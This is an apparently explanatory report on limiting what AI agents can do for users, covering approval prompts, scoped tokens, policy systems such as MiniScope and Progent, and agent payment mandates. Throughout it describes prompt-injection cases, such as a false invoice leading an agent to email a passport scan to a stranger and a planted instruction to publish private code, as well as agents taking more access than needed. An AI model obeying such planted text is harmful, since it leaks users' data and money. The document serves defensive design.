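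For the trip claim, the user would approve the plan and confirm both the visit to the bank's website and the email to the finance department. The agent would search the inbox and open receipts without asking each time. The user would make three decisions instead of dozens, each before an important step.

The timing of approvals matters as much as their number. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people's attention should go to the moments before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, since a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late". Yet only six of the 63 research papers and technical documents they examined clearly showed where a system placed its checkpoints. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) tested the placement of confirmations with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Confirmations at selected points during a task were preferred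 to a single one at the end by 81% of participants, and they reduced task time by 13.54%. The comparison shows that a single check at the end is not enough, but it doesn't establish how many checks would be too many.

A simulation by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, addresses the upper limit. Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, C, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. After ℓ reviews, reliability is

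r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C set at 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. Turan tested this on 125 coding-agent actions, with a model choosing which ones to send to the reviewer. When the model sent all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them ran without review.

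Turan stresses that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not direct evidence about real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse with repetition, which supports the curve's general shape, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. None of these studies compared Chrome's list with constant prompts, so the case for a short list is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

The list also has gaps. Visiting a bank's website can trigger the sensitive-site check, but the agent may be able to open a letter from the user's doctor in an ordinary mailbox without triggering any check, because opening it changes nothing and sends nothing. Google advises users to watch closely when the agent works on sites with financial, legal or medical information and calls monitoring the most important protection, but a short list is supposed to spare users that sustained attention.

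### When a prompt is worth the interruption

The choice of what to ask about can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the action is unwanted, q the chance that the user catches it if asked, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask if

p × q × L > c.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L, because the interruption costs c and the loss occurs only when the action is unwanted and the user misses it. Asking is better when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to the rule above. This assumes that catching the action prevents the whole loss and that the user never refuses something they wanted.

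*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, which covers when it is worth reducing uncertainty before acting. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. Its method subtracts a penalty for taking up the user's attention from the reward for completing a task, and limits how many questions an agent may ask in a session.

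Suppose the assistant is about to make a $500 payment. For illustration, assume a 1% chance that the payment is unwanted, a 60% chance (q) that an alert user would catch it if so, and a cost of 50 cents for the interruption. Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $500 = $3.00, six times the cost of the interruption. The next table changes only q. The two lower values are rates from Anthropic's coding study, used only to show the effect of a less attentive user.

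| User | q | Expected loss that asking prevents | Ask, if c = $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.60 | $3.00 | Yes |
| Inattentive | 0.17 | $0.85 | Yes |
| Tired, after many prompts | 0.05 | $0.25 | No |

The result changes at q = 0.10. Below that, the prompt costs more than it saves.

This result does not justify making the payment, because the rule only compares asking with acting unasked, and acting unasked still has an expected loss of $5.00. With a tired user, the assistant could hold the payment until the next morning, when a prompt might again be worth $3.00, or refuse to make it. For actions that the user can undo, Yan proposes a short countdown that lets them cancel, which reduces L instead of relying on q.

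Prompts also affect one another. If a run of trivial requests lowers q from 0.60 to 0.05, each later prompt about a $500 payment prevents $2.75 less in expected loss. That loss belongs in c, along with the user's time. It is easy to overlook because it appears only when something goes wrong. A designer who adds a confirmation to a calendar feature can therefore reduce the attention users give to payment prompts.

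An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of this attack, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time when 50 harmless ones came before it. A guard that sent only 26% of routine actions to the reviewer let no malicious actions through until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones.

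The hardest input to estimate is p. If the agent supplies it, a misled agent will supply a low number, because an assistant that treats the "claims desk" as real will not flag sending it a passport as unusual. This is a good reason to keep a fixed list of actions that always need approval, however confident the agent is. L is also difficult to estimate, at least for privacy. A wrong payment has an amount attached, but people would disagree widely about how bad it is for a stranger, or an employer, to learn which medicine they take. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that users also care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. A sent email can't be undone, even when it costs no money, so a household might reasonably require approval for every message to a new recipient and let the assistant file receipts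 on its own.

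## How can access be narrowed without stopping the work?

An approval prompt appears after the agent has chosen an action that its permissions already allow, so it helps only if the user notices the problem. Narrower permissions prevent the agent from taking the action at all. If the agent cannot delete files, for example, nobody has to catch an unwanted deletion. But when the user does want a folder cleared, they have to do it themselves or widen the agent's permissions.

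*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging these methods by the attacks they prevent, the legitimate actions they wrongly refuse, the burden on the user and the delay they add. Few published tests cover all four.

### Read-only access and expiry dates

The smallest change is to choose narrower scopes that the provider already offers. For the trip claim, the assistant only has to read the bank account, the payment app and cloud storage. It can download the expense form, fill in its own copy and attach that to the email, so it never has to edit a stored file.

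Email access is harder to narrow because the assistant has to send the claim. An agent with only Gmail's read and send scopes could find the hotel bill and write to the finance department. It couldn't trash anything, so it could not have emptied Summer Yue's inbox, but it could still send the passport scan to the "claims desk".

Agent makers don't always request the narrower scope. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for nine connections with the minimum that their advertised functions needed, and found that six requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connection was offered only for reading email, but its permissions covered 50 API methods (single operations, such as fetching one message), including deletion, when 32 would have been enough. ChatGPT can now send email, so some of the extra permissions now have a use.

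Expiry dates limit how long access lasts, but they need to be on the grant itself because an agent's software can renew short-lived tokens. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over time. If the user connects a bank account in June for one claim, every request the assistant makes may be proper, yet the connection can still be open in December, when it is no longer needed. If the connection ended a week after the trip, the user would have to sign in once more next time. This would not protect against a leak during that week, which could take seconds.

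### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

With token exchange, the user still gives a broad grant, but the agent doesn't use the broad token directly. An authorization server takes that token and issues another, limited to one user, one agent, one service and one task. For the card transactions in the trip claim, a call could go like this:

1. The user asks for the claim. The broad bank token stays in a store that the language model can't read.
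2. The assistant's software identifies itself to the server and requests a token for reading card transactions from 9 to 11 June.
3. The server checks that the user's grant covers the request and that the software belongs to the agent the user approved. It issues a token that expires in ten minutes.
4. The assistant presents the new token to the bank, which checks its limits and returns three days of transactions.

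| Limit in the new token | In this call | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account holder | Reading someone else's account at the bank |
| Agent | The assistant | Use by another program, if the bank checks who presents the token |
| Service | The bank | Opening files at the storage provider |
| Task | Card transactions, 9 to 11 June | Transfers, or two years of history |

This only works if the bank can enforce the dates and if Gmail and other services add similar limits. Software must also turn "claim back the costs" into a date range and a list of operations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes PAuth, a system that derives such limits from the user's wording. The paper also warns that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

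A token's contents also stay fixed once the server has issued it, as Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance*. If the hotel's charge doesn't reach the card until 13 June, the assistant needs another token. The difficulty grows when an agent passes part of the job to a second agent, because each handover should pass on less authority than the one before, and expressing that in OAuth takes several nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li propose instead that the system check every request against conditions such as an expiry time or a list of permitted files.

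Each handover also has to pass on the user's identity. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists losing it as a common fault, because later calls then run with the agent's permissions and the services can't apply the user's own limits. That would recreate the confused deputy problem Hardy described.

Until providers issue narrower tokens, an intermediary can restrict the agent's access. MiniScope, built by Zhu and colleagues, stores the user's real credentials and gives the agent a temporary session token. It intercepts each call, checks it against what the user has allowed, and only then attaches the real credentials. The service still receives a broad token, but the agent never holds it. Many agents lack this check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent can use but don't authorize each call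 by default.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

Under MiniScope, an agent starts with no access. It submits a plan of the tool calls it expects to make, and MiniScope calculates which scopes to request. MiniScope has already listed the API methods that each scope allows, using each service's public documentation. It ranks one scope above another if the first allows everything the second does and more.

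Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a wasteful result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods are available through more than one route. MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once and solves

minimize Σ cost(v) × x(v), with at least one chosen scope covering every planned call.

Here x(v) is 1 if scope v is chosen and 0 if not, and cost(v) is the number of methods the scope allows. In an invented example, a reading scope allows 30 methods, a sending scope allows 3, and a combined scope allows 50. For a plan that reads and sends, MiniScope picks the two separate scopes because their total of 33 is lower than 50. It keeps any scopes the user has already granted and looks for the addition that allows the fewest methods. The user can then allow the addition once, for the session or always, or refuse it.

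The number of methods in a scope is a crude measure of its danger. A scope whose only method sends money would score 1, while one with 30 methods for reading a calendar would score 30. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute other scores, but someone has to choose them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope's design does not address whether there is always a single best set of scopes. If one set exposes extra messages and another exposes extra files, which one grants the least privilege depends on whether the user would rather expose messages or files.

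Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. It added 1–6% to the time a task took. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the best commercial models found the minimum set only 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

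These tests did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks an agent completes under it. MiniScope guarantees that no call outside the granted scopes will run. If a hostile email tells an assistant with read access to delete messages, MiniScope has to ask the user for a wider scope, and the user can refuse. But once the assistant has permission to send the expense claim, MiniScope won't stop it from sending the passport scan to a stranger, because both emails use the same scope.

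### Progent: rules for each call

To block the passport email, a system has to check the recipient as well as the tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can do this. Each rule in its policy allows or forbids a tool when the tool's inputs meet certain conditions, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. For the trip claim, a rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is the finance department.

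A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything a stranger could have written. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change, based only on the call and not its result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can be true together, then compares the two. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set under the proposed one. If

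A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy allows nothing extra, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. A false invoice might fool the model into proposing a rule that allows email to the "claims desk", but the solver would classify that as an expansion. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink without approval but never grow.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which also wrote the policies.

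| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before, though with some other models it completed slightly fewer. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rules written before the agent read any hostile text.

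Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions. The main results also assume a careless user, because the test approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious recipient. Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them under standing rules, so they would probably have done worse.

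The AgentDojo results show less about privacy than about attacks, because Shi and colleagues allowed the agent to use non-sensitive read-only tools in every task. An agent could therefore read more than it needed and still score well. Progent also doesn't control what an agent writes in its answers, so it would not have stopped EchoLeak, where data leaked through a web address in Copilot's reply. A policy can also be wrong because the model misunderstood the request. If the model takes "claim back the costs" to include the colleague's half of the taxi fare, it may write a rule that allows the payment request.

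### Elastic least privilege: access that costs more the longer it lasts

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) starts with the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores code in collections called repositories. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and covers every repository the user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be safer, but the assistant would need more access if its next task were to fix the code or work in another repository.

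One proposal lets an agent's access expand temporarily and then return to a small baseline. The owner sets an envelope, the most access the agent may obtain without a change of policy, and the organization sets a ceiling, a list of operations and combinations of operations that it never allows. A separate program, the issuer, lends the agent any access beyond the baseline, up to the envelope. Each loan has a time limit and uses part of an access budget, which refills gradually and is separate from any spending limit.

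The cost per minute is

s × Σ(h × w),

summed over everything the agent has borrowed. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of that combination already present. One ceiling in the example forbids untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something, which is close to Willison's lethal trifecta. A session with one of the three has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The issuer refuses the third at any price. It also counts access the agent has already given back, because the model may still have the data in its context.

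In one worked example, an assistant has to fix a failing build, the process that turns code into a working program. It borrows read access at 1.5 units a minute while it finds the fault. Six minutes later it adds write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and six minutes after that it returns both. The total is (6 × 1.5) + (6 × 14) = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

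They also simulate an attack in which a planted instruction tells the assistant to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant borrows access to one private repository a minute, at a rising price, and gets eight before the price is too high. The ceiling blocks its attempt to publish. The owner receives a single request covering 22 more repositories, which looks strange for a job that was supposed to summarize issues.

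Parkinson and colleagues present the example as an illustration, with parameters chosen to make the idea visible. They haven't measured the rate of blocked attacks or completed tasks, and they don't know whether agents would respond to the prices. They do have reason to want such a signal. They cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

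Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling would also block the trip claim, because the assistant has to read email from strangers, read bank transactions and send a message, and the ceiling forbids combining all three. They accept that their rule will block legitimate work like this. They suggest either a one-time exception that the owner approves or a trusted step that passes cleaned data to a separate session. For the claim, the exception would mean one prompt just before the email is sent, when the user can check the recipient and the attachments.

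### Sites an agent may read and sites it may act on

An agent that works in a browser may have no scopes to narrow, because it uses the user's own sign-in. Chrome's designers instead limit its access by website. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins (roughly, websites). Parker describes two lists of origins. The agent may only read content from those on the read-only list, but it may also click and type on those on the read-writable list. When a page combines content from several sites, the browser can withhold the parts that come from unlisted origins, so the model never receives them.

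The gating function isn't exposed to web page content, which makes it harder for a hostile page to add itself to a list. A fixed check also stops the model from opening web addresses it has made up, unless they are known public ones. This closes a route like the one in EchoLeak.

For the trip claim, a hotel's public page about its charges could be read-only, while the employer's expense site would be read-writable. The bank's site also has to be read-writable, because the agent probably has to click on an account and set dates to find June's transactions. But the button for making a transfer is on the same site. Webmail has a similar problem, because the hotel bill and the doctor's letter share an origin. Origin sets can keep an agent away from unrelated sites, but they can't limit its reading to the relevant part of a site it needs.

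Google's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable list. Parker says the right balance is hard to find before people use the system, and that Google would adjust the gating to reduce friction. He gives no figures for blocked attacks or completed tasks.

### Predicting what the user would allow

All these methods still leave some decisions to the user. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether software could make those decisions by learning a person's preferences. They showed 205 people in the United States scenarios in which an assistant was about to share data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. Participants could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always.

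In the prediction model, a language model receives the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second system finds people who made similar choices and passes its most confident predictions to the language model. On new questions, the combination matched the person's own decision 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries.

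The average combines two kinds of error. The model wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people would have refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they would have allowed. People allowed about 69% of the requests in the test data. At that rate, out of 100 requests, the model would share data against the person's wishes about five times and block sharing they wanted about ten times.

The model is more accurate when it can leave hard cases to the user. At a strict confidence threshold, 94.4% of its decisions were correct, but it decided only 25.9% of requests.

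The results are worse for bank data. Accuracy was 80.3% for the banking tool, so an assistant that made ten such requests a week would get about two wrong. Most of these errors would probably be refusals, since the model refused 27.3% of the banking requests that people would have allowed. A wrong refusal might leave the hotel payment out of the claim until the user stepped in, but a wrong approval could send two years of transactions to an outside company, and the user couldn't take them back.

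For payment method details, such as card numbers, accuracy was 59.1%, and the model refused 87.5% of the requests that people wanted to allow. A sensible product would let the user decide these requests, as Wu and colleagues suggest for data on which people differ widely.

The test may also overstate the model's accuracy, because Wu and colleagues scored it only on "always" and "never" answers and left out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. Even a model that perfectly predicted what someone would click could give the agent data it doesn't need. When the study presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants' earlier judgments of whether it was necessary affected their choices, and those who believed the agent's mistake shared the data in 78.2% of cases. A model trained on those choices would learn to make the same mistake.

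### The case for broad access

Someone could reasonably prefer to give the assistant the whole mailbox rather than use these controls, because tasks change midway. The hotel's email may contain only a booking confirmation, so the assistant has to write to the hotel for a bill. The finance department may reply that it now wants claims through a website. An assistant that can handle surprises is much more useful than one that returns an error message, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies this flexibility as the reason developers hand over so many tools at the start.

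Narrow access can make an agent less accurate. Suppose the colleague who repaid the taxi fare in cash mentioned it in an email a week after the trip. An agent that could read only emails from the dates of the trip would miss that message and might request money the colleague had already repaid.

Narrow grants also produce permission prompts, and Parkinson and colleagues warn that people who want to get on with a job are likely to approve large increases in access. Approval fatigue makes this worse. A user who refuses access to the mailbox in the morning may, after repeated interruptions, allow it permanently by the afternoon. Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions fairly coarse for this reason, although finer ones would be more secure.

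Progent is the best published answer so far. Its policy can restrict how an agent uses a tool, for example by allowing email to only one recipient. Shi and colleagues compared it with a defence that chooses a set of tools before the task starts and removes the rest. That defence completed fewer tasks and let more attacks through because it had to allow or block each tool entirely. Progent also completed more tasks and blocked more attacks when its policy could change during the task, with every expansion approved, than when the first policy stayed fixed. A language model has to write the policy and revise it as the task proceeds, which adds work and requires some trust that the model has understood the user.

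The other systems are flexible, but each has a different drawback. MiniScope can add a scope partway through a task, but its simulated users faced confirmations on at least 18% of requests. Elastic least privilege groups requests for the owner and revokes access automatically, but nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. Token exchange can issue another narrow token for each new need, but only if the server can distinguish a real need from a planted one.

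Broad access is much easier to justify for searching than for sending. An assistant may have to look through many messages to find the receipt, but it usually knows from the start who should receive the claim. Limiting the recipients would therefore interfere little with the work, and it would stop the passport email even if the assistant could search the whole mailbox. It would not protect the user's privacy from the assistant or the company that runs it, so how much the assistant can read still matters.

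Expert recommendations on managing agents define least privilege as the minimum access an agent needs for its current task, adjusted as the task changes, with explicit authorization for any increase. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and universities, produced the recommendations after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026.

The recommendations also divide responsibility for limiting access. Developers should tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity, check access before each tool runs, and limit the rate of calls so that attempts to gain more access become visible. Organizations that deploy an agent should decide which actions need fresh authorization. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

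A household has no security team to set those rules. Under the recommendations, whoever controls the product enforces isolation, which for ChatGPT or Claude means OpenAI or Anthropic. By the same principle, those companies would also do most of the narrowing of permissions, since a user who connects Gmail to ChatGPT can't untick the permission to send.

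## How can an agent be allowed to pay when the user is absent?

Payments are easier to limit than messages or files because the user can set a maximum amount, and a bank, card network or shop can check each charge against it. A payment company can tell that a $75 charge exceeds a $60 limit without knowing anything about the purchase, even if a hostile email has fooled the agent. A mail service can count messages, but it can't measure how much harm one of them would do.

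Suppose the assistant that files the trip claim also orders the user's groceries every week, even when the user isn't around to approve the order. General access to the bank account would allow this, but it would also allow any other payment. The user would be safer with a permission that covers only groceries and is enforced by a company other than the assistant's maker.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

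Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a shared format for such grants, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. The designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary software with fixed rules to carry out every check, even at companies that use language models elsewhere.

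The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. The signature shows who signed the mandate and whether anyone has altered it since. A checkout mandate, which goes to the shop, covers what the agent buys. A payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money, covers the amount, the payee and the card. A mandate is open while it contains only limits, and closed once it applies to one particular purchase.

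A user who is present sees the final cart and signs the closed mandates directly. For a purchase in the user's absence, the process has seven steps:

1. The agent drafts open mandates and states what it thinks the user wants it to buy.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the user's wallet app that no language model controls, displays the drafts. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's matching private key.
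3. Later, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, a short string computed from it that would change if anyone edited it.
5. The credential provider, which holds the user's card details, checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and issues a payment token. The card network may make the same check.
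6. The shop checks the checkout mandates against the cart and the user's limits, then starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token is for this cart. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

The agent shows each company only the limits that company needs to check, so a supermarket doesn't learn which other shops the user has approved. If a company can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can refuse the mandate, and the agent can ask the user to approve the final cart instead.

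In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes to confirm that all the records concern the same purchase.

| Record | Who signs it | What it can show in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user, or the agent's maker after the user consents | The limits the user approved |
| Cart record | The shop | The items and price the shop offered |
| Closed mandates | The agent | The purchase the agent chose |
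| Receipts | The shop and its payment processor | Whether they accepted or refused it |

If the agent spent $75 under a $60 limit, these records would show which companies should have refused the payment. They are less useful if the limit itself was wrong. The agent drafts the mandate from the user's request and can misread it, and a user who approves the draft without reading it won't catch the mistake. The specification doesn't cover how the agent should turn a request into a mandate, how long companies must keep the records, how anyone retrieves them or how to resolve disputes.

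The first row of the table does not show that, in one version of the protocol, the agent's maker signs the open mandates with its own key after its app obtains the user's consent. That signature proves only that the maker vouched for the consent, so it is weaker evidence in a dispute with the maker.

A hijacked agent might also try to use one mandate for several purchases. AP2's documentation makes the agent's non-deterministic part (its language model) responsible for avoiding this, although that is the part an attacker would have hijacked. The documentation suggests one possible safeguard, fixed-rule code that checks each mandate before signing, and says only that payment companies "may" reject duplicates. A budget gives firmer protection, because whoever checks it must add each approved payment to a running total and refuse any payment that would push the total over the maximum.

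### Where the card networks enforce the limit

AP2 divides enforcement among the shop, the credential provider and, where it takes part, the card network. Visa's scheme puts more of it in the network. Visa says that an agent's request for payment credentials for a particular amount and shop has to match instructions the user has authenticated, and that the shop's later request for the money has to match the agent's request. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can set dollar limits and merchant categories that load directly into VisaNet, Visa's payment network. The limit should therefore hold even if the shop never sees the user's instructions. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reported that Visa partnered with OpenAI in June 2026 to bring the scheme to OpenAI's models.

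Mastercard has been less specific about who would stop a payment. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), describes Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of the user's instructions that Mastercard developed with Google and aligned with AP2. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, its scheme for purchases by agents. Fourez explains that the record would help shops decide whether to ask for confirmation and help settle disputes, but doesn't specify who would block a purchase over the limit. Eco, a payments company, describes Agent Pay tokens as issued by the network with explicit limits and short sessions, which suggests that the network would block it.

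Limits that cover several purchases are harder to enforce than limits on one, because someone has to track the total spent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with a $300 monthly grocery budget. Three purchases may each comply and a fourth may exceed the budget, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. If the agent uses several shops, no single shop can see the total.

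EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, published a framework to address this on 1 September 2026. It proposes shared "Intent Services" where payment companies could register the user's instructions, look them up and track their status. EMVCo suggests that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a shared "state" that lasts from one transaction to the next. The framework is a consultation draft, and no company has to adopt it.

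### Records scattered among companies

Even a clear instruction may never reach the company that takes the payment. In an August article in Fortune, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

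The order went through because the retailer received a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The token allowed checkout, but the instruction not to buy stayed with the agent's provider. Again, the token's scope was wider than the agent's authority, and here the two were recorded at different companies.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn each of the user's requests into limits that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, the limits might allow 15 minutes of searching but bar the agent from buying anything or passing authority to buy to another agent. The user would approve the limits and the provider would sign them. Every request the agent makes during the task would carry the same random reference number, so that investigators could later match the companies' records. The number itself would grant no authority.

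The important step comes at checkout, where the retailer would compare the order with the signed limits and refuse it if it broke them. Luitel says someone has to check the rule "where the money moves". A log kept by the agent's provider can't stop the order, though it can help the user get a refund later.

AP2 provides several of these pieces, but its signed limits apply only to payments made under a mandate. If the assistant is signed in to a shop where the user has saved a card, it can click "buy" without one. As with a shared password, the user's bank may not notice that the assistant made the purchase. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, doubts that his own bank would flag the activity of agents he had built as not his own. A user who sets up a $60 mandate should therefore also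 remove the saved card, or the agent could use it to spend more than $60.

Official work on the problem has started with businesses. NIST, the US standards agency, is studying how agents can prove their authority and keep verifiable records. But Luitel points out that NIST's proposed first project covers agents inside organizations and postpones work on consumer agents that deal with several companies.

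### Separate accounts for agents

A simpler approach is to give the agent its own account or card. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage and finance app, launched both options in May. Customers can open a trading account for an outside agent, which can trade only with the money they deposit there. They can also connect an agent to a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer controls. By default, the card connection does not let the agent see the customer's main card number or other Robinhood account information.

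Customers can disconnect the agent from the trading account with one tap and delete the virtual card with another. They can also choose to approve every card purchase. A later Robinhood product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approvals for trades as on by default. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, out of a customer base of 27.7 million.

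A separate account limits spending even if the agent ignores every instruction, because the agent can't reach the user's other money. Unlike AP2, it doesn't need shops to adopt a new protocol. But it doesn't restrict what the agent may buy, so an agent with a $200 card could spend it all on one pair of shoes. It may also do little for privacy. The Information reports that an agent with a trading account can analyse holdings across the user's Robinhood accounts, although it can trade in only one of them.

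The kill switch depends on the user noticing a problem. Robinhood sends a notification whenever the agent trades, but warns that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and be difficult to stop in real time. Disconnecting the agent stops new trades but doesn't reverse completed ones. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the risk of the agent's orders.

The problem Luitel describes could arise in disputes. Robinhood promises that its support team can review exactly what a customer asked the agent to do, but it states in its disclosures that it does not monitor or audit outside agents. It doesn't explain how its staff would see an instruction the customer typed into another company's chatbot.

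### How much a grocery rule puts at risk

Suppose the user allows one grocery order a week, of up to $60, for 90 days. In AP2, this could be a payment mandate with five limits:

- the supermarket as the only payee
- a maximum of $60 per order
- one order a week, up to 13 in total
- a total budget of $780
- expiry after 90 days

If the first order is on day 1, later ones can follow on days 8, 15 and so on up to day 85. That makes 13 orders, so the agent can spend at most 13 × $60 = $780. A user who notices a problem within the first week has at most $60 at risk, and one who notices in the second week has at most $120.

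The table compares this rule with a separate account and with login access to a bank account that holds $8,000.

| What the agent has | At risk if the user notices within a week | Within two weeks | Not within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly grocery rule | $60 | $120 | $780 |
| Separate account holding $120, with no top-ups | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Login to the $8,000 account | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 or more |

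If the agent has the login, the user could lose the whole balance on the first day, unless the bank's transfer limits or fraud checks prevented it, and could lose more once their salary arrived. Noticing quickly therefore helps much less than it does with the grocery rule, which spreads the possible loss over three months. The figures are maximum losses, and a user who receives the groceries they wanted has lost nothing.

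An earlier expiry date would further reduce the maximum the agent could spend. A 30-day rule allows five orders, or $300, but the user would have to renew it every month. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour.

Several small rules can also add up to a large risk. Ten rules like this one, for groceries, taxis, pet food and so on, would allow $7,800 of spending in 90 days, almost as much as the login exposes. A user who approves them one at a time may never see that total.

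The limits also have to be in the right units. AP2 defines the maximum per order in cents, so $60 is 6000, although one of its examples uses dollars and cents. It doesn't define a unit for the budget, but the example appears to be in dollars. A developer who entered the $780 budget in cents, as 78000, might set a cap of $78,000. The limit on each order would still hold, but the budget would no longer protect against extra orders.

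### Unwanted purchases within the limit

A cap can't prevent unwanted purchases within the limit. Suppose the assistant orders $58 of fresh food for delivery on 9 June, the day the user leaves for the three-day work trip. The supermarket, amount and timing all comply with the rule, and every signature is valid, but the food spoils before the user gets home.

Two of the overreach actions in Yan's experiment, the $12 travel insurance and the $25 lounge pass, would also fit under a $60 cap. A rule allowing payment only to the supermarket would block both, so a limit on the payee can stop purchases that a limit on the amount would let through. Neither limit would prevent hostile text in a product listing from leading the assistant to choose an overpriced brand of coffee from the right shop. AP2's documentation acknowledges this risk and relies on the limits to contain the loss.

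The user could also restrict the products. An AP2 checkout mandate can list acceptable items and quantities, and the shop must refuse a cart that doesn't match. This would keep out the expensive coffee, but it would also block the order if the listed milk were out of stock and the user hadn't approved a substitute. The specification doesn't support splitting one item list across several orders, and only payment mandates have a rule for weekly reuse. The user might therefore have to sign a new list for each weekly order, bringing back the approvals they wanted to avoid.

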